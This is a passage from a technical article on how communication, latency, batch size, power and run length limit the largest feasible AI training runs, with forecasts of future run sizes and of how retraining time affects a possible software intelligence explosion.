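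3. What is the baseline? Raffi and colleagues found efficiencies of about 80% to 95% for many configurations that spent 30% to 50% of the time on communication. This is possible because the smallest cluster in each comparison also spent a lot of time on communication. Efficiency measures only how much worse things get from there. It's also important to check that the GPUs, software and number format were the same.
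4. How large was the batch, and how long was each step? *MegaScale* used 6,144 sequences on 3,072 or more GPUs but only 768 on its smaller clusters, so a comparison between the two groups would mix two different jobs. A short step on the larger cluster is a warning that another increase in GPUs may help much less.
5. Does the time include failures? If not, divide it by a realistic productive share for a cluster of that size.

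Figures in *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training speed, show why the first two questions matter. For Llama 2 70B, the paper lists 123.6 trillion FLOP per second per GPU on 128 GPUs and 119.3 trillion on 1,024. Eight times as many GPUs therefore process tokens 7.7 times as fast, an efficiency of 97%.

The batch also grew eightfold, from 256 to 2,048 sequences, so each GPU had two sequences per step on both clusters. If each sequence had 4,096 tokens, the batch went from about 1 million to 8.4 million tokens. The next table uses Bergsma's law to estimate how much sooner the larger cluster would reach the same loss.

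| Minimum tokens for the run | Critical batch size | Increase in tokens needed | Increase in tokens per second | Speed-up to the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 46 million | 1.15 times | 7.7 times | 6.7 times |
| 100 billion | 12 million | 1.58 times | 7.7 times | 4.9 times |

The difference grows with further scaling. Suppose another tenfold increase, to 10,240 GPUs and a batch of 84 million tokens, kept the throughput per GPU at 119.3 trillion FLOP per second. A graph of tokens per second would still look like a straight line, but the 2-trillion-token run would be only 4.2 times as fast as on 1,024 GPUs.

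## The largest run that fits in three months

Developers usually use a larger cluster to train a larger model, not to repeat an old run faster. They can't make up for a shortage of GPUs by training for years, because the hardware and methods would be out of date before the run ended. Epoch AI notes that runs rarely last longer than six months. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much training compute fits into a fixed period, no matter how many GPUs a developer can buy.

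Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect three-month training runs on H100s to begin losing efficiency at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 500 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, a run reaches the latency wall, beyond which it can't finish in three months on any number of GPUs. Both figures depend heavily on how large a batch the developer can use.

### Why a growing model runs out of useful GPUs

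In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule. Putting it into the formula for training compute gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

Doubling the parameters therefore quadruples the compute, and the run needs four times as many GPUs to finish in the same three months. But if the batch size and number of layers stay the same, the run can keep only twice as many GPUs busy. As models grow, the run eventually needs more GPUs than it can use efficiently.

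To find that point, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a simplified network in which each layer consists of two weight matrices. They give every layer its own pipeline stage, cut the matrices into square blocks and split the batch into small groups of tokens, so that each piece of hardware multiplies one block by one group at a time. If the pieces are too small, moving the data takes longer than the calculation. For a dense model, meaning one without mixture-of-experts layers,

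largest efficient cluster = batch size × parameters / (4 × layers × w² × m)

Here w is the smallest efficient width of a block, and m is the smallest efficient number of tokens. The 4 comes from the two matrices in each layer and the two microbatches per stage that a zero-bubble schedule needs.

For H100s, the formula treats each eight-GPU server as one unit, because the links between servers are the slowest. The network's speed makes w about 26,400, and the memory's speed makes m about 590. With a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, the run needs the largest efficient cluster when the model has about 13 trillion parameters and training takes about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That cluster would have about 310,000 servers, or 2.5 million H100s, all running at their peak rate.

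A faster GPU can lower this limit. Both w and m rise with the speed of arithmetic, while more network bandwidth reduces w and more memory bandwidth reduces m. In the full formula, doubling the arithmetic speed without improving the links cuts the largest efficient run to a sixteenth, and doubling only the network bandwidth makes it 16 times larger until latency becomes the constraint. An H100 server has a slightly lower limit than an A100 server because it calculates about 3.2 times as fast but has only twice the network bandwidth and 2.2 times the memory bandwidth.

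### What the simulator adds

The formula leaves out many details, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also wrote a simulator. For a given amount of training compute, it works as follows:

1. It uses scaling rules to choose the model's size and shape, the number of tokens and the batch size.
2. It tries every way of dividing the work by data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, including which traffic goes over which links.
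3. It estimates the time per step from the speed of arithmetic, memory and network, the latencies and the pipeline bubble.
4. It looks for the smallest cluster that finishes within three months.

The batch size starts at 4.2 million tokens for a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP and grows as the one-sixth power of training compute. At 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a dense model would have a batch of about 27 million tokens and train for 9.7 million steps. To finish in three months, the run could spend only 0.8 seconds on each step, compared with 6.3 seconds in Meta's run.

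The table gives the largest three-month run that keeps utilisation at 80% or more of what a single GPU can sustain, which is Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's threshold for efficient scaling. The V100 is the generation before the A100, and sparse models are those with mixture-of-experts layers.

| GPU | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
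| H100 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 7 × 10^28 FLOP |

The simple formula gives limits for dense models that are close to the simulated ones, so it captures the main effects in the simulator. But the two share many assumptions, and nobody has tested either on a cluster of millions of GPUs.

One of those assumptions is that GPUs never fail. At 40% utilisation, a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 6.4 million H100s for three months. At Llama's interruption rate, a run on that many GPUs would be interrupted about every 28 seconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think failures at this scale are probably manageable, but Meta's method for 98,000 GPUs wouldn't be enough, because it stops the healthy groups for about three minutes per failure. A developer would need far more reliable hardware, much faster recovery, or newer GPUs powerful enough that fewer are needed.

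Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at the September 2024 rental price of $3.50 per H100-hour. At the same price, a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would cost at least $20 billion.

### The latency wall

A developer willing to waste GPU time can go beyond the efficient limit, but extra GPUs can't reduce latency. As in the earlier estimate for Llama, each step needs four matrix multiplications per layer in sequence (two in each direction), so

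minimum time per step = 4 × layers × latency

The run takes 20 × parameters / batch size steps. All of them have to fit into the available time, which gives

parameters ≤ time × batch size / (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI assumes a three-month run, a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. Under these assumptions, the largest model that could be trained has about 365 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion, and takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train. The run would take 1.8 billion steps of 4.3 milliseconds each. It would need at least two billion H100s, even if every GPU worked at its peak rate.

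The GPUs couldn't work at anything like that rate, because the shortest possible step leaves most of the pipeline empty. Filling the pipeline triples the minimum time per step, so the largest model that fits in three months has a third of the parameters and needs a ninth of the compute. That is about 3 × 10^30 FLOP if the model has 100 layers, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume.

On ordinary H100 clusters, bandwidth becomes a problem long before this. The exception is Nvidia's H100 SuperPOD, which has special links that give each server 4.5 times the usual network bandwidth. The work could then be divided so finely that the weights fit into the small, fast memory on the chips. If bandwidth were the only limit, the formula would allow efficient runs of up to 10^34 FLOP on such a system, but latency would stop efficient scaling at 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

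### Larger batches and deeper models

Training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the latency wall and the efficient limit in the simple formula both vary with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. Meta has already used a batch of 16.8 million tokens, about four times the size in Epoch AI's calculation. With everything else unchanged, a batch that large would raise the latency wall 16-fold, to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP. Training for nine months instead of three would raise either limit ninefold.

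Larger models also have more layers, however. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a rule to the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained:

layers ≈ 3.67 × (parameters in millions)^0.27

This gives 120 layers for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126. For a model with 365 trillion parameters it gives about 750, so the 120 layers in Epoch AI's calculation look far too few. The calculation is still reasonable if the batch size grows at a similar rate to the number of layers, because only the ratio between them matters. When both grow according to the baseline rules, the latency wall is at about 7 × 10^31 FLOP.

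The rule for layers rests on weak evidence. Hoffmann's team didn't test whether a shallower and wider model would have done as well, so the rule describes how many layers researchers used rather than how many they needed. If a developer could keep the depth roughly constant while the batch grew, the limit on run size would rise by several factors of ten.

The baseline growth of the batch comes from a theoretical argument. As a model improves, its predictions become harder to distinguish from the real distribution of text, so each update needs more examples to find a useful direction. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore suggest that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the loss that training can still remove. By the Chinchilla results, this loss is roughly inversely proportional to the one-sixth power of the training compute.

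They and Epoch AI also tried two faster rules based on experiments: the law of Zhang and colleagues, and one from Bi and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Batch size rule | Growth with training compute | End of efficient scaling on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | power of 0.17 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues | power of about 0.24 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Bi and colleagues | power of 0.33 | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

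The differences are so large because a larger batch makes a larger run possible, and the rule then permits a still larger batch for that run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the last figure rather optimistic, partly because Bi's team trained many of its models on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends. At that scale, money and electricity would run out long before communication became the problem.

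The measurements described earlier favour the middle row, if the growth continues. Zhang's law gives a batch of about 105 million tokens for a run at the baseline limit, which uses 260 trillion tokens. Bergsma's law gives about 87 million when adjusted to the same 20% increase in tokens. Both are more than three times the 27 million that the baseline rule allows.

Merrill's measurements, in which the tolerable batch levelled off at 16.8 million tokens, suggest a much lower limit. If the batch stayed at that size while the number of layers followed the rule above, efficient scaling would end at about 3 × 10^28 FLOP under the simple formula, and the latency wall would be at about 8.5 × 10^30. So 2 × 10^28 is a sensible estimate if critical batch sizes stop growing soon, and 3 × 10^30 is more likely if they don't. The longest runs behind the two growth laws are hundreds of times shorter than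 the runs considered here, so a forecaster should allow for both possibilities.

The baseline is too optimistic in assuming 20 tokens per parameter while using the critical batch size. McCandlish's formula implies that a run at that batch size needs twice the minimum number of tokens, which would take more compute and time.

### Tokens per parameter and sparse models

The latency wall is effectively a limit on tokens. With Epoch AI's values, a three-month run can process at most about 7.3 quadrillion tokens, whatever the size of the model. A developer who wants more than 20 tokens per parameter must therefore choose a smaller model, which reduces the total compute in proportion.

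At Llama's 39 tokens per parameter, the latency wall would drop from 2 × 10^31 to about 10^31 FLOP, and the efficient limit would also drop by about half. The real reductions would probably be smaller, because a smaller model has fewer layers and training on more tokens raises the critical batch size.

Using fewer than 20 tokens per parameter raises both limits. At 10 tokens per parameter, they would double. But the model would be worse than a smaller one trained with the same compute, so Epoch AI doubts that developers would choose to raise the limits this way.

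Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that a sparse model needs 20 tokens per parameter, even though each token uses only some of the parameters. Suppose each layer has eight experts and every token goes to one of them. The model then takes an eighth of the compute of a dense model with the same number of parameters, but just as many steps at the same batch size, so both limits are an eighth as high.

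They offset this in their baseline by assuming that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the number of experts. The two effects cancel exactly in the simple formula, but in the simulations the result depends on the hardware. On H100s, the efficient limit is 3.5 times higher for sparse models than for dense ones.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge they have little solid evidence for these assumptions. If the best number of tokens depended only on the parameters each token uses, sparse models would have the same latency wall as dense ones even without a larger batch. The factor of 3.5 is therefore a weak reason to expect sparse models to scale further.

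### Faster networks

Better hardware could also raise the limits. The next table shows where efficient scaling ends for simulated H100 clusters with different networks. "Low latency" means a tenth of today's delays, both within and between GPUs.

| Network | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 7 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Low latency | 1 × 10^29 FLOP | 7 × 10^28 FLOP |
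| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 FLOP | 7 × 10^29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed and low latency | 5 × 10^31 FLOP | 1 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Unlimited bandwidth and low latency | 9 × 10^31 FLOP | 6 × 10^32 FLOP |

For sparse models, lower latency alone doesn't help. For dense models, once all the GPUs have NVLink speed and low latency, even unlimited bandwidth wouldn't double the size of the largest efficient run.

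It would be hard to combine NVLink speed with low latency. A tenfold cut in latency would bring the delay between GPUs to only a few times the delay of reading a GPU's own memory, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think this may be the limit for anything like current technology. They conclude that better networks will extend efficient scaling by at most a factor of 100. According to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware since the V100 came out in 2017. Larger batches therefore seem a more promising way to raise the limits.

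### Power, chips and data

Communication limits matter only if developers can obtain enough hardware, electricity and training data to reach them. In a 2024 report on scaling to 2030, Epoch AI compared the latency wall with these three constraints. Its ranges are 80% confidence intervals for the largest training run possible by 2030.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
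| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Latency wall | | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 FLOP |

Given all these limits, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Power would limit them first, followed by the supply of chips.

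Epoch AI estimates that the cluster for Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts of power. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take about 5,000 times the compute. Epoch AI assumes that GPUs will become four times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic will double their efficiency again, and that runs will last three times as long. Power demand would then rise only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts. This is slightly more than Epoch AI expects at one site, so the developer would probably have to train across several. Epoch AI expects the connections between data centres to allow runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP, so they are less of an obstacle than the power supply.

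The report's more detailed latency calculation includes four sequential matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, rather than the two in the simple derivation. Each has a delay of about 14 microseconds, including communication within a server. The total is roughly 110 microseconds per layer per step, about three times the simple derivation's result. When the exchange also involves other servers, the delay grows with the logarithm of their number. In an example with 300 million H100s, it reaches 400 microseconds per layer.

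These longer delays don't lower the limit much, because the report also assumes a batch of 60 million tokens (the rumoured batch size of GPT-4) and a run of nine months. With 120 microseconds per layer, the limit is 700 trillion parameters and 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Cutting the run to three months on the same assumptions would lower this to about 10^31 FLOP, half the figure from the simple derivation. The two calculations roughly agree, but partly by coincidence, because they use very different batch sizes and latencies.

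Epoch AI's projection of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 is ten times the efficient limit of 2 × 10^28 for a three-month run. Longer training accounts for much of the gap. By the square rule, a nine-month run on H100s could stay efficient up to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and larger batches or faster links would raise that limit further.

But the constraints also interact. The 2030 report notes that its GPU count is too low because utilisation worsens with scale. If communication halved utilisation, the same run would need twice as many GPUs and nearly twice the power to finish in the same time. A developer with a fixed power supply would then be limited to a run about half the size. Communication could therefore reduce the size of the largest run in 2030, even though that run would be far below the latency wall.

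### How close current runs are

In its 2024 article on data movement, Epoch AI put the largest known run at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with training compute growing by a factor of four to five each year. It predicted that runs would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in around three years, or late 2027.

The article's own numbers imply a somewhat later date, between mid-2028 and early 2029. Growth from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP is a 400-fold increase, which takes 3.7 years if compute grows fivefold a year and 4.3 years if it grows fourfold. Three years is about right for the round figures in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper, which puts the limit at about 10^28 FLOP, or a hundred times the largest run of the time.

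As of July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimated that the compute of leading language models had grown about five times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Grok 4's run is ten times larger than the largest in the 2024 article. Reaching 2 × 10^28 FLOP, another 40-fold increase, would take 2.1 to 2.7 years if compute grew four to six times a year.

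If growth continued without interruption from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest training runs would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP between August 2027 and March 2028. If no developer had trained a larger model by July 2026, the same growth would start a year later and reach that size between August 2028 and March 2029.

Pretraining may take even longer to reach the limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because the limit applies only to pretraining, while estimates for reasoning models can include a lot of reinforcement learning. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models.

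The article attributes the pause mainly to a shortage of GPUs and a better use for them, so the pause isn't evidence that communication had become a limit. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed GPUs to serve its users and run experiments. Meanwhile, training models to reason had become a much cheaper way to improve them.

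A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP was not expected before 2027. At growth of five times a year, reaching 2 × 10^28 FLOP would take almost another two years, which points to around 2029.

Nobody outside the companies knows how large the newest runs are. Developers of closed models often disclose too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI has estimated the compute of some language models from their benchmark scores. Such an estimate can't serve as independent evidence of how compute affects performance, and it may be too high for a model that owes its scores to better methods. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but those totals combine research, training and serving users, so we can't work out the size of a single run from them.

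An undisclosed run could bring the date forward considerably. If a developer had already used 2 × 10^27 FLOP on a pretraining run by July 2026, a further tenfold increase would take about 1.4 years with compute growing fivefold a year. Pretraining would then reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2027, almost exactly when Epoch AI predicted.

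## Using training time in forecasts of AI progress

A forecaster can estimate the compute of a future training run from the hardware and the time available:

training compute = number of GPUs × peak rate per GPU × utilisation × duration × productive share

Epoch AI attributes the fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020 to more chips, better chips and longer runs. A forecast that extends only these trends assumes that utilisation and the productive share of training time stay constant.

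### What each limit does to a compute forecast

| Limit | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Communication, pipeline bubbles and stragglers | Lower utilisation |
| Checkpoints, restarts and repeated work | Lower productive share |
| Operations that must run in order | A minimum duration, however many GPUs there are |
| Critical batch size | No change in compute, but the model learns less from it |

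The last effect is easy to miss because the GPUs stay busy. Training at the critical batch size takes 2 × 10^28 FLOP to produce a model that small batches could have produced with 10^28 FLOP. Anyone who predicts a model's abilities from its training compute has to correct for this separately.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 140 days, at 40% utilisation and with 90% of the time productive. The run uses 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The forecast for a run three years later assumes that compute grows fivefold a year, with a factor of 1.4 from longer runs and a factor of 3.6 from more and faster GPUs. The next table adds one limit at a time.

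| Forecast | H100 equivalents | Duration | Utilisation | Productive share | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting run | 100,000 | 140 days | 40% | 90% | 4.3 × 10^26 |
| All trends continue | 4.6 million | 384 days | 40% | 90% | 5.4 × 10^28 |
| Duration stops at 8.6 months | 4.6 million | 262 days | 40% | 90% | 3.7 × 10^28 |
| Utilisation also falls | 4.6 million | 262 days | 27% | 90% | 2.5 × 10^28 |
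| Productive share also falls | 4.6 million | 262 days | 27% | 75% | 2.0 × 10^28 |

The 27% comes from assuming that utilisation falls by 7% each time the number of GPUs doubles, as it did when Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384. Together, the limits reduce the run's compute by a factor of 2.6. But hardware grows so quickly in this example that the developer reaches 5.4 × 10^28 FLOP only about ten months later than in the simple forecast. Falling utilisation accounts for about four of those months.

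The 7% figure could be too low or too high. Fernandez's growing-batch experiment implies a loss of about 11% per doubling, which would leave utilisation at 21%. But the loss could also be smaller, because larger models give each GPU more work and the 4.6 million H100 equivalents would be fewer, newer GPUs. The example may also count some of the loss twice. If utilisation was already falling in past runs, the fivefold trend includes that decline, and the hardware must have grown faster than 3.6 times a year.

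Small differences matter most when a forecast counts models above a fixed threshold. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Lower utilisation would put some of them below the threshold, even if their developers owned the same number of GPUs.

### How long a run is worth continuing

Epoch AI estimated from 38 language models released since 2020 that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Each model was among the five largest by compute when it came out.

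The same analysis puts the longest worthwhile run at 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the current trend continues, the largest runs will reach this length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

The argument for a maximum is about when to start. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by a certain date. Starting earlier gives the GPUs more time to calculate, but starting later lets the developer use better GPUs and algorithms. If these improve at a continuous rate *g*, and the run lasts *L*, then

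useful compute per dollar is proportional to L × e^(−gL)

This is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware becomes 1.35 times as good for its price. The two rates add up:

g = ln(3) + ln(1.35) = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 per year

1/g = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The formula gives a broad peak rather than a sharp cutoff:

| Length of run | Useful compute per dollar, relative to the best length |
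|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A developer with a good reason to train for a year would therefore lose little by this measure. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead uses one year as the practical maximum and forecasts that the largest runs will reach it around 2029, with an interval of 2026 to 2036.

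*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post from a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI's researchers, challenges the reasoning behind an earlier version of this estimate. New GPUs appear every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months usually doesn't give the developer better ones. A company can also keep using its GPUs after the run, but the model assigns their whole cost to that run. If a developer could rent any number of GPUs for any length of time, the best plan would be to wait until the last moment and rent an enormous cluster. This wouldn't work, partly because training can't use unlimited GPUs at once.

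The post also compares the model with 95 real training runs. These runs used GPUs that were on average about two and a half years old, which roughly halved the compute per dollar. Longer runs got much more compute per dollar, so most developers could have gained by training for longer. People associated with EleutherAI said that researchers don't plan around hardware and software progress in this way, because that progress is too hard to predict.

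This is good evidence that developers didn't choose the length of their runs by maximising compute per dollar, but weaker evidence against the limit itself. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which ruled out only the strictest version of the model, with its maximum of 5.4 months. That version also assumed a developer who waits will have a larger budget. Epoch AI has since dropped this assumption from its main estimate, because developers can add newly bought chips during a run.

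The objections to the hardware assumptions also affect only a small part of the current estimate, since 1.10 of the 1.40 comes from better algorithms. Without any hardware progress, the best length would rise only to 10.9 months. It would be a more serious problem if developers adopted new algorithms mid-run, because they would then lose less by starting early. The post reports that this sometimes happens.

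Nine months is therefore a reasonable central assumption for a forecast, but not a hard limit. It also depends on algorithms continuing to improve at their current pace. If they became ten times as efficient each year instead of three times, the best length for a training run would fall to 4.6 months.

### Replacing longer runs with larger clusters

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. In more recent figures, run length grows by a factor of 1.4 a year and training compute by a factor of five, so longer runs account for about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If runs stop getting longer, compute will grow by a factor of 3.6 a year unless developers expand their clusters faster.

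For training compute to keep growing fivefold a year, the total speed of the GPUs in a run would have to grow just as fast. The largest sites aren't growing that fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record for power has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. If training compute grew only as fast as computing capacity at the largest site, a tenfold increase would take 1.9 years, compared with 1.4 years at fivefold growth.

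Developers can get around this by training at several sites, as Epoch AI says they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. They can also use a larger share of their existing GPUs for one run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. But taking GPUs away from experiments could slow the search for better algorithms.

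Extra GPUs are also an imperfect substitute for extra days, because a longer run adds compute without splitting each step across more GPUs. In the three-year example, replacing all the growth in duration with GPUs would make the cluster 2.7 times larger. At a 7% loss per doubling, it would lose about 10% of its output.

*Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, gives a guess that adding GPUs stops helping at around a million. The essay doesn't derive this figure, which is lower than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculations suggest for very large models. It can still remind forecasters to check any projection with several million GPUs in one run.

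### When AI has to train its own successors

Training time also matters in forecasts of AI improving AI. If AI systems took over all the research at an AI company, they would find better algorithms, which would produce better systems, which would find still better algorithms. Progress could then accelerate without more GPUs. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

One objection is that the company still has to train each new model from scratch. If a new generation takes 12 months, including 3 for training, and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the cycle still takes 3.9 months. Even if everything else took no time, the cycle would take 3 months.

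Tom Davidson examines the objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration without preventing it, because better algorithms can also shorten training. If an algorithm halves the compute needed for a given model, a company can train that model in half the time or a smarter one in the same time as before.

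He starts from the number of times software efficiency must double before progress becomes twice as fast. He roughly estimates five, although it could be as low as two or more than ten. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company must also halve the training time, which takes one more doubling. It then needs six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling had been enough without retraining, the company would need two, a much larger delay.

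Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put this into a growth model. Leaving out some constants, it is

rate of software improvement = R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

S is the level of software and R is research effort. L is the AI systems' labour, which grows in proportion to S, while C is the compute for experiments, which stays fixed. The other symbols have these meanings:

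- α is the importance of labour relative to compute (median 0.5).
- λ reflects the lower returns when more researchers work in parallel (median 0.6).
- β reflects how much harder improvements become to find (median 0.25).

Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. With the median values, that factor is 2^(−0.05), so each doubling is about 3% shorter. At that rate, software would have to double 20 times before progress became twice as fast, but Davidson and Houlden give five as their rough median when they discuss retraining. With 20 doublings, adding one for retraining would cause a delay of only about 5%.

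In their simulations, software progress has a ceiling, so it eventually slows. They estimate a probability of about 60% that software progress would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Including retraining changes these probabilities by no more than two percentage points, partly because the company can lengthen its runs again as progress slows, which makes the slowdown more gradual.

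### Two spreadsheets with much longer delays

Davidson also built two simple spreadsheets, one with retraining and one without. Both begin when AI has just automated AI research, after a training run of 10^29 FLOP. At first, algorithms double in efficiency about every month, roughly ten times the current pace. In the version with retraining, half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the AI continuously.

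The next table gives the number of months until AI capability becomes infinite in the model. Real progress would hit some limit before then, but the times are useful for comparison.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run lasts 100 days | First run lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

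Retraining makes the process about three times as long if the first run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30 days. Some of this delay may come from using only half the compute for research, rather than from waiting for training.

The 20% estimate is much lower because it assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as AI takes over more of the research. In the spreadsheets, automation happens suddenly, while runs still take 100 or 30 days. Forethought therefore expects a larger delay if automation is sudden than if it is gradual.

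The earlier formula for the best length of a run supports the gradual version. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the best length would be about six weeks, because a longer run would produce a model built with badly outdated methods. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to shorten their runs as soon as progress sped up, if they were technically able to.

### Can the runs get that short?

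Davidson notes that retraining could cause a much longer delay if companies can't divide the work among enough GPUs. Their ability to do so depends partly on how an algorithm saves compute.

Suppose five doublings of efficiency allowed Meta to train a model as good as Llama 3.1 405B with 1/32 of the compute, on the original 16,384 GPUs. If training time fell in proportion to compute, the run would take 2.1 days instead of 68.

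If the new algorithm needed only 1/32 of the text, each step could stay the same and the run would need far fewer of them. But a shorter run also has a lower critical batch size, which by Bergsma's law would fall from 113 million tokens to about 23 million, close to Meta's batch of 16.8 million. The run would then take about 3.2 days, 21 times shorter rather than 32 times. This is only an illustration, because a new algorithm might change Bergsma's law.

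If the algorithm instead allowed a model with 1/32 of the parameters to perform equally well, the run would still need 0.93 million steps. To finish in 2.1 days, the cluster would have to complete each step in 0.2 seconds. In Fernandez's experiment, utilisation was below 15% on only 256 GPUs when steps took roughly that long. Meta could use fewer GPUs to improve utilisation, but then the run would take longer.

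*Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* describes a more extreme possibility, in which the most efficient algorithm can't use many GPUs at all. For example, the model might train on one carefully chosen example at a time, with each choice depending on what the model had just learned. Using more than a few dozen or a hundred GPUs would then only slow training down. The essay puts the probability of such a shift to serial training at less than 25%. If it happened, a forecast based on the number of chips could be badly wrong, because a developer with one very fast chip might finish years before a competitor with a million ordinary ones.

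Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas give a baseline limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP for an efficient three-month run on H100s, or about 2.4 × 10^28 for 100 days. As a rough estimate, the spreadsheet's first run, at 10^29 FLOP, would be about four times the limit. Halving both its compute and its duration would double that ratio, because the limit falls to a quarter when the duration is halved.

If batches can grow as Zhang's law predicts, the same reasoning suggests that the run could shrink much further, from 100 days to about 10, before losing efficiency, while its compute fell from 10^29 to 10^28 FLOP. Faster links between GPUs would allow even shorter runs. Davidson's assumption is therefore plausible for a roughly tenfold reduction in training time, provided that critical batch sizes keep growing, but it can't hold indefinitely.

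### What a minimum training time would do

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies what happens when each cycle of improvement takes a certain amount of time. He calls this the generation time. If *A*(*n*) is the AI's capability after *n* cycles and *T*(*n*) is the length of cycle *n*, then

A(n + 1) = A(n) + improvement in that cycle

elapsed time = T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n)

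For capability to become infinite by a certain date, the company must complete infinitely many cycles before then. This is possible only if the cycles keep shortening quickly enough. For example, cycles of 100, 50, 25 days and so on would all fit into 200 days. But if every cycle takes at least 10 days, only a finite number can fit into any period, so capability can't become infinite by any date, however much each cycle adds.

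Progress could still be fast with this minimum. If each cycle doubled the AI's capability, the company would reach the 10-day minimum after about six months and then keep doubling capability every 10 days. Ord considers this exponential growth plausible once cycles can't get any shorter. He expects progress to accelerate while AI shortens the cycles, then continue at a steady, very fast rate, and finally level off.

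The infinite values in Davidson's spreadsheets therefore depend on training time falling without limit. This makes the exact number of months less meaningful, but it doesn't undermine his main conclusion, since he expects some other limit to stop progress first.

### Improvements that don't need a new pretraining run

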